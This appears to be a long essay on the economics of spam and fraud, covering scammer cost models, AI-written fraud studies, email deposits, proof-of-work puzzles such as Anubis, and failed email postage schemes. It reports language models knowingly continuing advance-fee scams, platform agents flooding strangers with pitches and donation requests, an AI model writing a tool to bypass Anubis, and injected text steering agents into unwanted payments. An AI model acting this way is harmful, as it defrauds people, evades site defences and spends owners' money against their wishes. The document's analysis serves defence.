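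Frauds that take money directly from the victim can earn far more from each success but also require more work. Herley (2012) bases a well-known argument on this in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* On a website that catalogues scam emails, 51% of the emails name Nigeria as the source of the promised fortune and another 34% name another West African country. This seems foolish, since many people associate Nigeria with this kind of scam.

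Herley argues that the first email costs the scammer almost nothing, but every reply begins a long exchange of emails and sometimes phone calls. The scammer loses money on anyone who replies but later backs out. An absurd opening keeps most of those people from replying, so the few people who reply are the ones most likely to pay.

For the same reason, scammers don't target many of the people who would fall for a scam. If a victim yields 99 times what a failed attempt costs, attacking everyone in a group pays off only if at least 1% of them are potential victims. Otherwise the scammer has to guess who is promising. In one of Herley's examples, a successful attack yields nine times what a failed one costs, and the scammer can tell a potential victim from someone else 90% of the time. The most profitable plan then reaches 82% of potential victims if one person in ten is a potential victim,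 but only 34% if one in a hundred is, because finding the rest would cost more than they would yield.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian emails because the format is easy and familiar, and earn very little, while a smaller number of better emails make most of the money. This objection doesn't change the arithmetic of labour costs, but a practice can be common without being profitable.

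### When a model answers the replies

Herley's argument depends on a cost that nearly disappears if a language model conducts the correspondence. In one example, Herley uses a cost of $20 per attempt. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) uses model prices of $10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. At those prices, a conversation in which the model reads 30,000 tokens and writes 5,000 costs 45 cents.

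Here is what this could do to a scammer's choice of opening. The reply rates are invented, and each victim pays $1,000:

| Opening email | Replies per million | Share of repliers who pay | Gain per email if a conversation costs $20 | Gain per email if it costs 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 10 | 10% | 0.08 cents | 0.10 cents |
| Plausible | 1,000 | 1% | A loss of 1 cent | 0.95 cents |

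The plausible email loses money when people answer the replies, because 99% of the conversations end without a payment. It earns nearly ten times as much as the crude one when a model answers them. The scammer then makes about twelve times as much per email as before, and finds ten victims per million emails instead of one. Almost all of the improvement comes from being able to talk to people who won't pay.

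An average charge of half a cent on the opening email would make the crude email unprofitable but not the plausible one, so the scams that are easiest to recognise would disappear first.

Cheap conversations also weaken a defence that Herley suggests, in which people would reduce scammers' profits by giving them more false leads. AI systems can now pose as victims, and *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates one that kept scammers engaged for an average of 12.2 turns over 10.9 days. If a human scammer spends $20 of effort on each conversation, a few such decoys could consume the profit from a real victim, but each would waste only 50 cents if a model ran the scam. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) expects that scammers will also automate the screening of decoys and that both sides will have to keep improving their agents.

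### Measurements of AI-written fraud

Recent studies measure individual steps of an AI-run fraud. None follows a message from sending to money lost, which Kanich and colleagues nearly did for pharmacy spam, but together the recent studies give some idea of the size of g.

Writing is cheap but not free. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* looks at emails that a model tailors to one person using their public social media posts, and finds that each costs between 0.2 and 0.4 cents to generate. This is 250 to 500 times what a Storm message earned. A sender who pays for individual tailoring therefore can't be in the business of selling pills at Storm's success rate, so the messages that AI tailors to their readers should come mostly from senders with more to gain. (A spammer who sends one AI-written text to everybody pays for it only once.)

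People respond to deceptive messages much more often than Storm's figures might suggest, provided the messages reach them. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites studies of simulated phishing in which about 9–20% of people fell for the message. The paper itself tested AI agents that process email for their owners. With the worst instructions the researchers could devise within a valid configuration, the agents failed more than 97% of the time. This is a worst-case rate, not a typical one. But if many owners use the same flawed configuration, a fraudster who finds wording that works can use it on all their agents.

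Models also seem able to win people's trust over a longer period. In romance-baiting, a scammer spends weeks building an apparent friendship or love affair before asking for money. Criminal operations now use human workers for this, many of them trafficked or coerced, and each worker manages dozens of conversations. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 22 participants exchanged messages for seven days with one human and one language model, believing that both were human. They rated the model as more trustworthy, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human. The difference is about six people, and complying with a request in an experiment is easier than handing over savings. Still, the result suggests that replacing the human workers with models wouldn't reduce what the scams earn.

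A fraudster also needs a model that will cooperate. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested ten models as sellers in an online marketplace scam where the buyer pays an advance fee for something that never arrives. Grok refused in all 120 of its conversations. Most of the others took part nearly every time, and 73% of the conversations they took part in ended in payment, typically by the third turn. Among the models that took part, this share ranged from 22% for Opus to 93% for Kimi. In at least 133 of the conversations that ended in payment, the model had identified the scam but continued.

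This 73% comes from a marketplace, where buyers are already interested, so it isn't a response rate for messages to strangers. It does imply that refusals by models add little to a fraudster's costs, since anyone whose model refuses can switch to another.

Losses per victim are harder to estimate, though the total is large. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* cites a US Federal Trade Commission estimate that fraud may have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, after an allowance for unreported cases. That figure covers fraud by every route, including phone and in person, so it isn't directly comparable with Rao and Reiley's $200 million for spam. But it is nearly a thousand times larger, and a sender who takes even a small share of it has much more to spend on deposits than a seller of pills.

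### Break-even deposits

The largest deposit a sender would risk is the gain per message divided by the forfeiture rate. The table shows this deposit for a forfeiture rate of one half, which would require diligent readers, and for a rate of one in 1,000, roughly the rate at which Goodman and Rounthwaite found that users complained about spam. The calculation excludes the cost of having money tied up in deposits.

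| Message | Gain per message | Break-even deposit if half are forfeited | Break-even deposit if 1 in 1,000 is forfeited | Basis for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy spam, per message sent | 0.0008 cents | 0.0016 cents | 0.8 cents | Measured revenue, 2008 |
| Crude scam, people answering | 0.08 cents | 0.16 cents | 80 cents | Invented example above |
| Offer of a $25 service that one reader in 10,000 buys | 0.25 cents | 0.5 cents | $2.50 | Assumed |
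| Pharmacy spam, per message in an inbox | Up to 0.6 cents | 1.2 cents | $6 | Rough estimate from 2008 data |
| Plausible scam, a model answering | 0.95 cents | 1.9 cents | $9.50 | Invented example above |
| Tailored phishing: 10% are fooled, and 1% of those lose $1,000 | $1 | $2 | $1,000 | Measured response, assumed losses |
| False invoice for $50,000 that one company in 1,000 pays | $50 | $100 | $50,000 | Assumed |

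The largest gain is about six million times the smallest, so no single figure for "what spam earns" could guide the choice of deposit. In the earlier example, the choir would risk up to 17 cents and the caterer up to $16.70. If half of unwanted senders lost their deposits, a five-cent deposit would stop the first five kinds of message without deterring the choir or the caterer. Stopping the phisher would take more than $2, which is too much for the choir. A deposit large enough to stop the false invoices would exclude the caterer too.

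If only one sender in 1,000 lost the deposit, a five-cent deposit would stop only pharmacy spam with Storm's success rate. Slow refunds would lower the figures in that column, but they would also burden honest senders. The case for deposits against ordinary junk therefore depends less on what junk earns than on whether readers claim the money. Deposits may not deter well-aimed fraud even if readers claim them diligently.

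### Agents that kept selling to nobody

All these calculations assume that senders stop when sending loses money. In September 2026, agents on iLands, the platform whose pitches to software makers Kgomo discusses, provided an unusual test of that assumption. People set up these agents to look for paid work on the internet, and each agent is supposed to pay for the tokens it uses from its earnings.

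In *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Tedium's Ernie Smith reports receiving more than a dozen pitches in three days, mostly offering to do research for about $25. One began by correcting a myth about the origin of the 404 error code, which appeared in a poem on the site's error page. Smith, a freelance writer, observed that the agents were competing for the same work. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists offers to check an article for $20, to describe the view in online street photographs, and to explain, for a fee, what an AI agent is. One agent offered a news tip that agents were selling and "almost nobody's buying". Another complained that a stranger had emailed it demanding unpaid work.

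Some of the agents asked for donations. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who writes about AI consciousness, counted about 40 emails from agents in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for a donation or offered work for pay. Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, apologised and said a review had found no instruction from the platform and no human coordination behind the emails. The company added an unsubscribe link and said it was considering limiting how much the agents could send.

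Every pitch already used up some of these agents' tokens, which acted as a sort of postage. If almost nobody bought anything, the agents should have stopped under the sender's rule.

One reason they might not is that it takes a long time to discover that a pitch is worthless. Suppose that a pitch costs 0.3 cents in tokens and a sale brings in $25. The agent breaks even if it makes one sale in about 8,300 pitches. To be 95% confident that it is doing worse than that, it has to send about 25,000 pitches without a single sale, at a cost of $75. If a deposit raises the average cost of a pitch to five cents, the break-even point is one sale in 500. The agent now needs only 1,500 failures to be equally sure, but these also cost $75. Whatever the charge, finding out costs three times the price of a sale. What the charge changes is how many strangers receive a pitch along the way. (An agent that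 researches each recipient probably spends more than 0.3 cents, in which case the deposit makes less of a difference.)

Herley describes the same difficulty for human scammers. Someone who has made 500 attempts without finding a victim can't easily tell whether the plan is bad or they have just been unlucky. A human scammer may then run out of money or patience. On a platform like iLands, new owners can keep arriving with new agents, and each agent may repeat the experiment from the beginning. If 10,000 owners each gave an agent $20 to spend on pitches, the agents could send 67 million pitches at 0.3 cents each, but only four million at five cents. A deposit would reduce the number of pitches even if no agent ever worked out that it was losing money, because the agents' budgets would run out sooner.

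That depends on owners not adding more money. An owner who enjoys watching an agent try to earn a living may be happy to pay for it as a hobby, whether or not it makes any sales. The agent may also have instructions to keep looking for work and nothing else to spend its balance on. In that case, a pitch with almost no chance of success is still a better use of its last few cents than leaving them unspent.

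Kanich and colleagues took Storm's continued sending as a sign that pharmacy spam was profitable. That inference is fair for a professional operation with programmers to pay, but not for thousands of amateurs who can each afford to lose a little money. The amateurs may sell almost nothing, so a deposit calculated from their sales could be close to zero. To deter them, a deposit has to be large compared with what they are willing to lose.

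## When the sender pays with someone else's money or machines

The sender's rule assumes that the sender bears the cost of the deposit. A sender who bears only a tenth of it will accept a deposit ten times as large, and one who bears none of it will accept any deposit. Many spammers were already in this position in 2004, because they sent their mail through other people's computers. Today a sender might use a stolen card, a leaked account key or someone else's AI agent.

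### How long the puzzle has to take

The fullest analysis of this problem is Laurie and Clayton's 2004 study of proof of work. They asked how long a puzzle would have to take to stop spam if every email required one, and whether ordinary senders could still send their mail.

Laurie and Clayton first estimated how much legitimate email each computer sent. Industry estimates implied that people sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day and spammers about 47 billion. Roughly 40% of the legitimate email came from mailing lists, which Laurie and Clayton exempted because a list can't solve a separate puzzle for every subscriber. Dividing the rest among some 260 million computers gave an average of about 60 messages per computer per day.

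If spammers buy their own computers, a basic $500 PC that lasts a thousand days costs them 50 cents a day, and electricity and an internet connection add another 50 cents. Laurie and Clayton assumed that a spammer with 100 machines would want to clear $100 a day, so each machine has to bring in $2. Spammers then charged advertisers about 0.005 cents per message, so each machine had to send 40,000 messages a day. A puzzle that took 2.2 seconds per message would prevent that. But spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents, and puzzles might push the price back up by making spam scarcer. At that price, each machine would need to send only 2,000 messages a day, and the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

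A limit of 2,000 messages is 33 times what the average computer sends. However, spammers would buy fast machines, while everyone else would use what they already had. The best puzzles depend on memory speed, which varies less between machines than processor speed does, but even these ran four times as fast on some machines as on others. That reduces the margin from 33 times to about 8.

If spammers take over other people's computers, the owners pay for the hardware and electricity, so Laurie and Clayton asked instead how many puzzles the hijacked machines could solve. They assumed a million machines, which was plausible because one security company thought a single virus, MyDoom, had infected that many in January 2004. Bringing spam down to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each hijacked machine to 250 messages a day, only about four times as many as the average sender sends. To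 enforce that limit, each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds.

Hijacked machines are also harder to find when they solve puzzles than when they send spam. Recipients report spam and internet providers can see it leaving the machine, but nobody outside can see a program that does calculations while the owner isn't using the processor.

The small margins matter because the amount of email people send varies so much. Laurie and Clayton checked one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider, leaving out a few whose machines had viruses or faults. Although 93.5% sent fewer than 60 messages that day, a few sent far more.

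| | Spammers buy machines | Spammers hijack a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per spamming machine per day | 2,000 messages | 250 messages |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Margin over the average sender | 8 | 4 |
| Customers who exceed the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers who exceed the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are worse because many people switch on a computer, send all their email and switch it off, whereas a spammer's machine can solve puzzles all night. Some of the customers over the limit were running mailing lists, which might be exempt, but Laurie and Clayton expected that others were online businesses. They concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email was not viable. Five years later, in *Will Proof-of-Work Die a Green Death?* (2009), Adam Shostack had still not seen a full refutation.

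### What the measured revenue changes

Laurie and Clayton had little evidence about what spam earned. They tentatively put the response rate at 0.003%, based on newspaper reports. Kanich and colleagues later measured the Storm botnet's pharmacy spam and found a rate about 370 times lower, and revenue of about 0.0008 cents per message sent.

Neither paper combines the two sets of figures, but we can. At Storm's revenue, a machine that costs $1 a day has to send about 127,000 messages a day to pay for itself, so a puzzle that took it 0.7 seconds would make it lose money. An ordinary computer that took four times as long per puzzle could still solve about 530 times as many as the average sender needs. If spammers had to buy their machines, proof of work would look quite practical.

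This calculation is rough because it compares machine costs from 2004 with revenue from one 2008 campaign that had 28 attempted purchases. If solving a puzzle also got messages past the filters, each message might earn up to 0.6 cents. A machine would then cover its daily costs with 167 messages, so each puzzle would have to take almost nine minutes to remove the profit. A phisher who expects to make $1 per message could cover those costs with a single message, so the puzzle would have to take all day. A short puzzle might therefore be useful against pharmacy spam in addition to filters, but not instead of them.

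The result for hijacked machines doesn't change, because the 346 seconds was calculated from the number of machines and the target for spam, not from what spam earns. Hijackers with a million machines, each sending 250 messages a day, would still take in about $2,000 a day at Storm's rate, with hardly any expenses. If puzzles limited them to those 250 million messages, they would want to send whatever earned the most per message, which is more likely to be fraud than pill advertising.

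### Sparing honest senders the work

Laurie and Clayton's critics mostly accepted that giving every sender the same puzzle wouldn't work, and looked for ways to give honest senders fewer or easier puzzles.

Back (2004), the inventor of hashcash, objected in a mailing-list post that the calculations left out CAMRAM, a system that required proof of work only for a sender's first message to a recipient. If one message in twenty is a first contact, the average computer needs to solve three puzzles a day instead of 60, and the margin against a million hijacked machines rises from about 4 to more than 80. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that the paper was meant to test proof of work alone, and that CAMRAM and similar systems might change the calculations but would "introduce lots of complications".

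Someone who hijacks a computer may also control its owner's email account and address book, and can then write to the owner's friends without solving any puzzles.

Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, proposed making the puzzle's length depend on the sender's record. New senders get a long puzzle, and after several acceptable messages they get a short one. If a filter detects spam from them, they go back to the long puzzle for a while. One reason to start everyone with the long puzzle is that an anti-spam company had found that more than 95% of email from previously unseen internet addresses was malicious.

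In *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, Liu describes a simulation of this scheme with a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate email. On average, each spam message took about 349 seconds of computing and each legitimate one took 52. An ordinary computer could send about 1,660 legitimate messages a day, which is enough for nearly everyone, but sending 60 would keep it busy for 52 minutes.

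John Levine, in CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email*, objected that spammers probably had many hijacked machines in reserve and could look up which ones had good records and send from those. The owners would then lose their good records and complain to their internet providers. A reader pointed out that these owners could still send email after a six-minute puzzle, but Levine's reply implied that they would still call to complain. He also reported that Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of proof of work, agreed that hijacked machines had made it unusable.

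Another approach is to require puzzles only for suspicious messages. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, suggested about an hour of computation for each message that a filter identifies as spam. If the filter is right 99.9% of the time, a legitimate message takes an average of 3.6 seconds of work, about a thousandth of what spam takes, and a spammer can send only about 24 messages per machine per day. If the filter is right 95% of the time, a legitimate message takes about a twentieth as much work as spam. Legitimate messages that the filter misjudges are delayed rather than lost, so the filter can be stricter. Ten million hijacked machines could still send 240 million messages a day (the paper gives 24 million, apparently by mistake).

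But spammers can give up on every message that requires a puzzle and rely on those the filter misses. If the filter missed 0.1% of the 47 billion spam messages sent each day in 2004, 47 million would get through without any work. Gardner-Stephen would temporarily block machines that repeatedly refuse to solve puzzles, but a spammer with a botnet can switch to other machines.

### The return of proof of work

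Proof of work came back in 2025 as a defence for websites. Crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, had begun to overload many small sites, and their operators suspected AI companies were responsible. Some operators installed Anubis, a program that makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle much like hashcash's before it can load a page. The default puzzle takes about 65,000 attempts on average, and solving it gives the browser access to the site for a week.

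Ormandy calculated in *Anubis* (August 2025) how long a crawler would need to get access to every site that uses Anubis. The calculation assumes 11,508 such sites, one for each person who had bookmarked the project on GitHub. A small cloud machine that Google provides for free could make about two million attempts per second and get a week's access to all of these sites in about six minutes.

A crawler that spreads its requests over many internet addresses has more puzzles to solve. In an online discussion of Ormandy's article, Symbiote described more than a million requests to one site from over 500,000 addresses, apparently belonging to hacked computers. Another commenter pointed out that such a crawler would need 500,000 solutions, which would take a little over four hours of processor time at Ormandy's speed. jsnell, a commenter on the same forum, valued two hours on a server's processor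 at two cents. At that rate, which is a rough figure and not a provider's list price, 500,000 solutions would cost about four cents. If the computers were hacked, their owners would have paid this instead of the crawler's operator.

Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, estimates that an ordinary visitor waits one to five seconds, including the time to load the page. If people around the world solve ten million puzzles a day, they spend about 230 person-years waiting each year. Zakaria also estimates that the default puzzle takes 130 milliseconds in a browser and 1.3 milliseconds in a purpose-built program. That is a hundredfold difference even without a faster machine, while Laurie and Clayton were worried about a fourfold difference in speed between spammers and other people. Zakaria had only asked an AI model to read a Linux mailing list, and the model wrote a program to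 get past Anubis.

Even so, Anubis was effective at first. Slashdot, a technology news site, reported in March 2025 that only about 3.2% of requests to a server run by GNOME, a free software project, had passed the test. That August, Andy (2025), who works for the hosting company BitFolk, relayed news that crawlers had learned to solve the puzzles. In November, Brucker (2025) wrote in *More attacks by dump AI-bots* that Anubis still greatly reduced the load on servers, but expected more crawlers to solve the puzzles as more websites used them.

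By late August 2026, crawlers were solving puzzles 16 times as hard as the default to reach kernel.org, which hosts the Linux source code. Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator there, reported that Anubis, the software that sets the puzzles, and some analysis of the requests removed about 45% of traffic. An estimated seven million bot requests a day still got through. If each had required its own puzzle, a purpose-built program could have solved a day's puzzles in 39 hours of processor time, worth about 40 cents. Solving them in a browser would have cost about $39.

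These costs are so low that the early success probably came mainly from many crawlers having no software for solving the puzzles. A new puzzle on messages could work for a while for the same reason, so a trial of only a few weeks might make it seem much more effective than it is.

According to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Anubis's own documentation says that proof of work should complement stronger methods, such as recognising a program by its technical characteristics. In September 2026, Iaso announced in *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* that the next version would also offer memory-intensive puzzles, which should reduce the advantage of special hardware such as graphics cards. These puzzles don't help much against hijacked home computers, which have the same kinds of processors and memory as everyone else's.

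In *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) tried to make AI agents spend tokens instead. They designed word puzzles that a language model can solve only by generating a lot of text, so solving one costs up to 9.2 times as much as creating it. A web-browsing agent solved the puzzles in two to five minutes, while human participants took 11 minutes and solved only some of them. The difficulty for humans would be a serious drawback on a public website, but not for messages between agents. The larger problem is that an attacker with a leaked key to someone else's model account can solve the puzzles at that person's expense.

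A message can usually wait longer than a visitor to a website, so its puzzle can be much harder. Kornai (2026) proposes that each new submission to ClawXiv, an archive for research that people and AI models write together, be vouched for by an author already in the archive. A newcomer who knows nobody there could instead solve a puzzle that takes about one hour of computation, which Kornai calls "negligible for legitimate scholarship, prohibitive for bulk spam". The puzzles are on the project's list of future work.

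At jsnell's rate, this hour of processor time costs one cent. Even if the true price is five times as high, a thousand submissions would cost only $50. Writing the papers would probably cost more, since a 10,000-token paper costs 30 cents at $30 per million tokens. The puzzle would slow down a spammer with one laptop, but not one who can rent or hijack a few hundred processors. To cost as much as a $5 deposit, the puzzle would have to take 500 hours, or about three weeks, on a single processor.

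### When the deposit is stolen

A deposit in money has one advantage over a puzzle, because people are more likely to notice missing money than a busy processor. Someone whose agent was hijacked could see deposits leaving the account, but might never find out that a hijacked computer was solving puzzles for a spammer. The missing money gives owners a reason to fix the problem, which few owners of infected computers had in 2004.

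A deposit paid from a stolen wallet works much as it would if the money were the sender's own, because the thief could keep the money instead. Risking $1 of it on a message makes sense only if the message is likely to earn more than the thief expects to lose. A deposit charged to a stolen card deters less, because the owner may cancel the card at any moment, which makes its credit worth less to the thief. If a thief can sell the card for only a tenth of what it could buy, spending $1 of its credit costs the thief about 10 cents, so the deposit has to be ten times as large to have the same effect.

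Deposits are least effective when an attacker can use the money only to send messages. Suppose an owner takes the sensible precaution of giving an agent $20 that it can spend only on deposits. An attacker who gains control of the agent can't use the $20 for anything else, so they have no reason to avoid losing it.

Under an attention bond, senders who spend someone else's money may be able to turn the deposits into cash by also acting as the recipient and claiming the forfeited deposits. Paying forfeited deposits to someone else would prevent this, but recipients would then have less reason to judge messages.

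An attacker can sometimes spend someone else's money without breaking into anything. *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (Vaziry, Rodriguez Garzon and Küpper, 2025) describes payments between agents through x402, a protocol in which a service replies to a request with a price and the agent sends the request again with a signed payment attached. A valid signature authorises the payment, so anyone who obtains the signing key can pay. Even if the key is safe, an attacker may be able to mislead the agent that uses it. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent payments, points out that payment systems check whether a transaction follows the owner's rules without checking whether whatever produced it is trustworthy. If text in a message or web page persuades an agent to make a payment the owner wouldn't want, the payment can still have a valid signature, an acceptable amount and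 a permitted recipient.

The recipient of a message therefore can't tell from the deposit whether the agent's owner wanted to send it. But owners can limit the damage. The table shows how the main kinds of limit that Zhang and colleagues discuss would apply to deposits.

| Limit | What it contains | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions only | Spending on anything except messages | Harmful messages with deposits |
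| Maximum per payment | A single large loss | Many small losses |
| Maximum total per day | The loss in one day | Similar losses every day until the owner notices |
| Owner's approval | Payments the owner recognises as wrong | Payments that look normal |

A maximum per payment is the weakest of these limits against bulk messages, since an attacker can send as many small deposits as the balance allows. Zhang and colleagues also note that several agents can work together while each stays within its own limits. The wallet or payment service has to enforce the limits, because an agent misled by an attacker may ignore its own instructions.

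Which deposits count toward the daily total also matters. Suppose an attacker controls an agent that has $20 and must post a five-cent deposit with each message. If recipients keep half of the deposits, the money runs out after about 800 messages. If they keep only one in 1,000 and the rest come back quickly, the agent can send about 400,000 messages, and the balance may fall so slowly that the owner sees little change. A limit on money lost would hardly restrict this agent. A limit of $1 a day on deposits posted, whether or not they come back, would stop it after 20 messages each day.

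At that rate, a million hijacked agents could send 20 million messages a day, compared with the 250 million that Laurie and Clayton would allow. A caterer with forty prospects would need two days to write to them all under the same limit. But the caterer's owner can raise the limit without raising it for anyone else, whereas in Laurie and Clayton's scheme everyone had to solve the same puzzle. The agents with the highest limits would then be the most valuable to hijack, so their owners would have to protect them especially well.

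## Why email postage and bonds were not adopted

Hijacked computers would have been a serious problem if email had cost money, but none of the paid schemes that companies tried to build grew large enough to show how serious. The most successful bond scheme gave senders easier access to about a quarter of the world's mailboxes, but its owner later decided that the bond was unnecessary.

### Microsoft and the forecast of 2004

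Microsoft Research began working on email postage in 2001, according to InternetNews' *Gates Wants to Can Spam — Fast*. It named the project Penny Black after the first adhesive postage stamp. *The Penny Black Project* lists four things a sender might provide as postage: processor time, memory use, proof that a human was involved, and "plain old cash".

In January 2004, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told the World Economic Forum in Davos that spam would be solved within two years. *Jousting at Spam Windmills* (Gunderloy, 2004) lists the methods he had in mind. The sender would solve a puzzle only a human could solve, perform a computation that took substantial processing power, or receive a bill from the recipient if the email was unsolicited. eWeek's *Save the Mails* reported at the time that Gates preferred a digital stamp known as "payment by risk".

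Two years later, CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* reported that payments for email were no closer to adoption than they had been in 2004. Spam had fallen only from 77% to 68% of email traffic, by one security company's count. One analyst thought Gates had been right anyway, because filters had made spam manageable.

Microsoft did release a version of the computation. Outlook 2007 could attach a "postmark" to outgoing mail, which showed that the sender's computer had done some work. Office Watch's *Postmarking your emails Outlook* says that the option was on by default and that most people wouldn't notice the delay. Microsoft's *How to Enable or Disable Outlook E-Mail Postmark Validation* explains that the company's mail server could check the postmark and was then less likely to mistake the message for junk. Microsoft removed the feature in the next version, and its *Discontinued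 features and modified functionality in Outlook 2010* doesn't give a reason.

### A bond for each company

IronPort, an email security company, announced its Bonded Sender program in August 2002. A company that joined posted a single bond to cover all its mail, rather than a deposit on each message. TRUSTe, a nonprofit that certified websites' privacy practices, checked how the company collected email addresses and handled requests to unsubscribe. IronPort then added the company's internet addresses to a list, and email providers that used the list let the company's messages past their main filters.

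*How Microsoft's Deal with Ironport's Bonded Sender Affects Bulk Emailers* (Roberts, 2004) reports that about 50 companies, including Amazon, had joined Bonded Sender by May 2004. An agreement with Microsoft's Hotmail and MSN had just raised the scheme's coverage to 230 million mailboxes. A business that sent five million messages a month paid $750 to apply and $2,000 a year for a licence, and posted a $1,000 bond. If complaints exceeded about one per million messages, Bonded Sender deducted $20 for each and donated the money to a foundation. TRUSTe's director said that some senders were losing money this way and that others had failed to get in (Microsoft, 2004).

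The bond was small for the amount of mail it covered. It came to 0.02 cents for each message sent in a month, and 50 chargeable complaints would have used up the full $1,000. If recipients had complained about one message in 1,000, the rate Goodman and Rounthwaite estimated for spam on MSN TV, a month's fines would have been about $100,000. But the fines stopped when the bond ran out, according to MediaPost's *Return Path Acquires Whitelist Company*, and Bonded Sender suspended companies that drew too many complaints. A sender of this size probably cared more about losing its place on the list than about losing $1,000.

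Return Path, which helped marketers get their email delivered, took over the scheme in April 2005. That June it examined campaigns by 20 clients and reported that their delivery rates had risen by an average of 20% after they joined (Davis, 2005, *Return Path*). This was a before-and-after comparison by the company selling the scheme, but the scheme clearly covered plenty of mailboxes. In April 2006 Return Path dropped the bond, tightened the standards and renamed the scheme Sender Score Certified (Gupta, 2006, *Return Path Drops Bond Requirement*). It kept inspection and the threat of expulsion.

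### Five cents from Vanquish

Vanquish, a small company near Boston, came much closer to the attention bond. A stranger risked five cents on each message, and the recipient decided whether the sender lost the money. ClickZ's *Vanquish Set to Launch Anti-Spam Fee Service* describes the original plan, in which marketers would open accounts holding about $2.50, enough for 50 penalties. Senders without an account would have to answer a question simple enough for a preschool child, and people in the recipient's address book could write freely.

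Vanquish changed its plan for who would receive forfeited deposits. In Forbes' *Pay up* (2003), four cents of each forfeited deposit went to the recipient's internet provider and one cent to Vanquish. By 2006 the recipient was to collect all five cents, according to Chief Marketer's *V for Vanquishing Spam*, which raised the concern that people might try to earn money by rejecting mail they had asked for.

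Forbes also reported on a free trial offered to 400 customers of eight small providers. The service stopped all spam, but users had trouble installing it and waited longer for their mail. Philip Raymond, the founder, hoped to have 35 million users by the end of 2003. The company was spending $38,000 a month, and Raymond had recently begged its advisers for another $75,000, enough for about two months.

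The trial is weak evidence that deposits work, because software that refuses mail from anyone who hasn't posted a deposit will stop spam even if nobody ever posts one. Marketers had little reason to open an account, since each provider had an average of 50 potential users. In a later mailing-list exchange, John Levine, the critic of proof of work, called Vanquish "a complete failure".

### Certified mail at AOL and Yahoo

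Goodmail, which started in 2003, sold postage. It vetted bulk email senders and charged them for each certified message. AOL and Yahoo would deliver these messages without the usual filtering, mark them as certified and take a share of the fee. BetaNews' *AOL in Spat Over Certified E-Mail 'Tax'* (2006) gives the price as a quarter of a cent to one cent per message. At the lower price, five million certified messages a month would have cost $150,000 a year, compared with Bonded Sender's licence fee of $2,000.

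The plan prompted a campaign called DearAOL.com, led by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation. Its supporters included the political group MoveOn and the charity Oxfam America. The EFF feared that a provider earning money from certified mail would let its free service for other bulk senders get worse, until small charities and clubs had to pay too. AOL replied that its share of the money would be tiny and that it only wanted to stop losing legitimate commercial mail.

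AOL then made the dispute worse by blocking emails that mentioned the campaign's website. One AOL customer quoted by the EFF couldn't send the link to her own account. However, Seltzer (2007) noticed in *Goodmail, One Year Later* that many of the petition's nearly 46,000 signatures had names such as "buy vicodin online" and linked to spam sites. The campaign eventually reached what the EFF called a sort of détente, in which AOL and Yahoo promised to keep their free lists of approved senders.

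Certified mail began to reach AOL's users in May 2006. By February 2007 Goodmail claimed just over 300 brands as customers, but Seltzer found signs that they weren't sending much. Yahoo said it was only testing the system, and the American Red Cross, which Goodmail named as a user, hadn't finished setting it up. Seltzer also found no evidence that free delivery had got worse. Comcast, Cox, Verizon and Roadrunner later joined.

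Yahoo stopped giving priority to mail certified by Goodmail in February 2010. *Goodmail shutting down* (2011), by the email delivery specialists Word to the Wise, says that Yahoo wanted more control over incoming mail and didn't want a contract that obliged it to deliver messages. Word to the Wise inferred that Goodmail was certifying companies whose mail Yahoo's users disliked. If so, Marshall Van Alstyne was roughly right to predict in 2006 that the fee would discourage swindlers but encourage advertising.

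Goodmail closed on 8 February 2011, after talks with a possible buyer collapsed. Word to the Wise thought that companies with good practices already reached the inbox, and that the small improvement Goodmail offered wasn't worth the price. EmailKarma's *Goodmail announcement* attributes the closure to the complexity of the software and the lack of growing support from providers. Return Path's certification survived without a bond. Return Path recommended senders but left providers free to filter those senders' mail, and Yahoo began showing images by default in messages from senders Return Path had certified.

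### Stamps for charity

The last notable email scheme tried to give people a reason to join even if no one else had yet. *CentMail* (Goel, Hofman and colleagues, 2009) proposed that people donate one cent to charity for each email they sent. A line at the end of the message would name the charity and mention any matching donation. Many Americans already gave to charity, so they could cover their postage at no extra cost by redirecting part of what they gave, with $100 paying for 10,000 messages.

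CentMail's server stored a short code computed from the text of each stamped message. The recipient's software computed the same code and used it to look up how much the sender had donated and how many times people had already checked the message. If a sender donated $1 and sent identical copies to a million people, only the first 100 to check would see a donation of at least one cent per reader. Goel and colleagues expected filters to treat the other copies as unstamped.

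The researchers worked at Yahoo and had a working prototype, with add-ons for several email programs. They said they were pursuing its adoption within the company, but Word to the Wise's *E-Postage Just Won't Die* cited contacts at Yahoo who said that the project was purely research and that Yahoo Mail had no plans to develop it.

These schemes tested quite different things:

| Scheme | What the sender put up | Greatest reported reach | What became of it |
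|---|---|---|---|
| Bonded Sender | One bond per company | 250 million inboxes | Return Path dropped the bond in 2006 |
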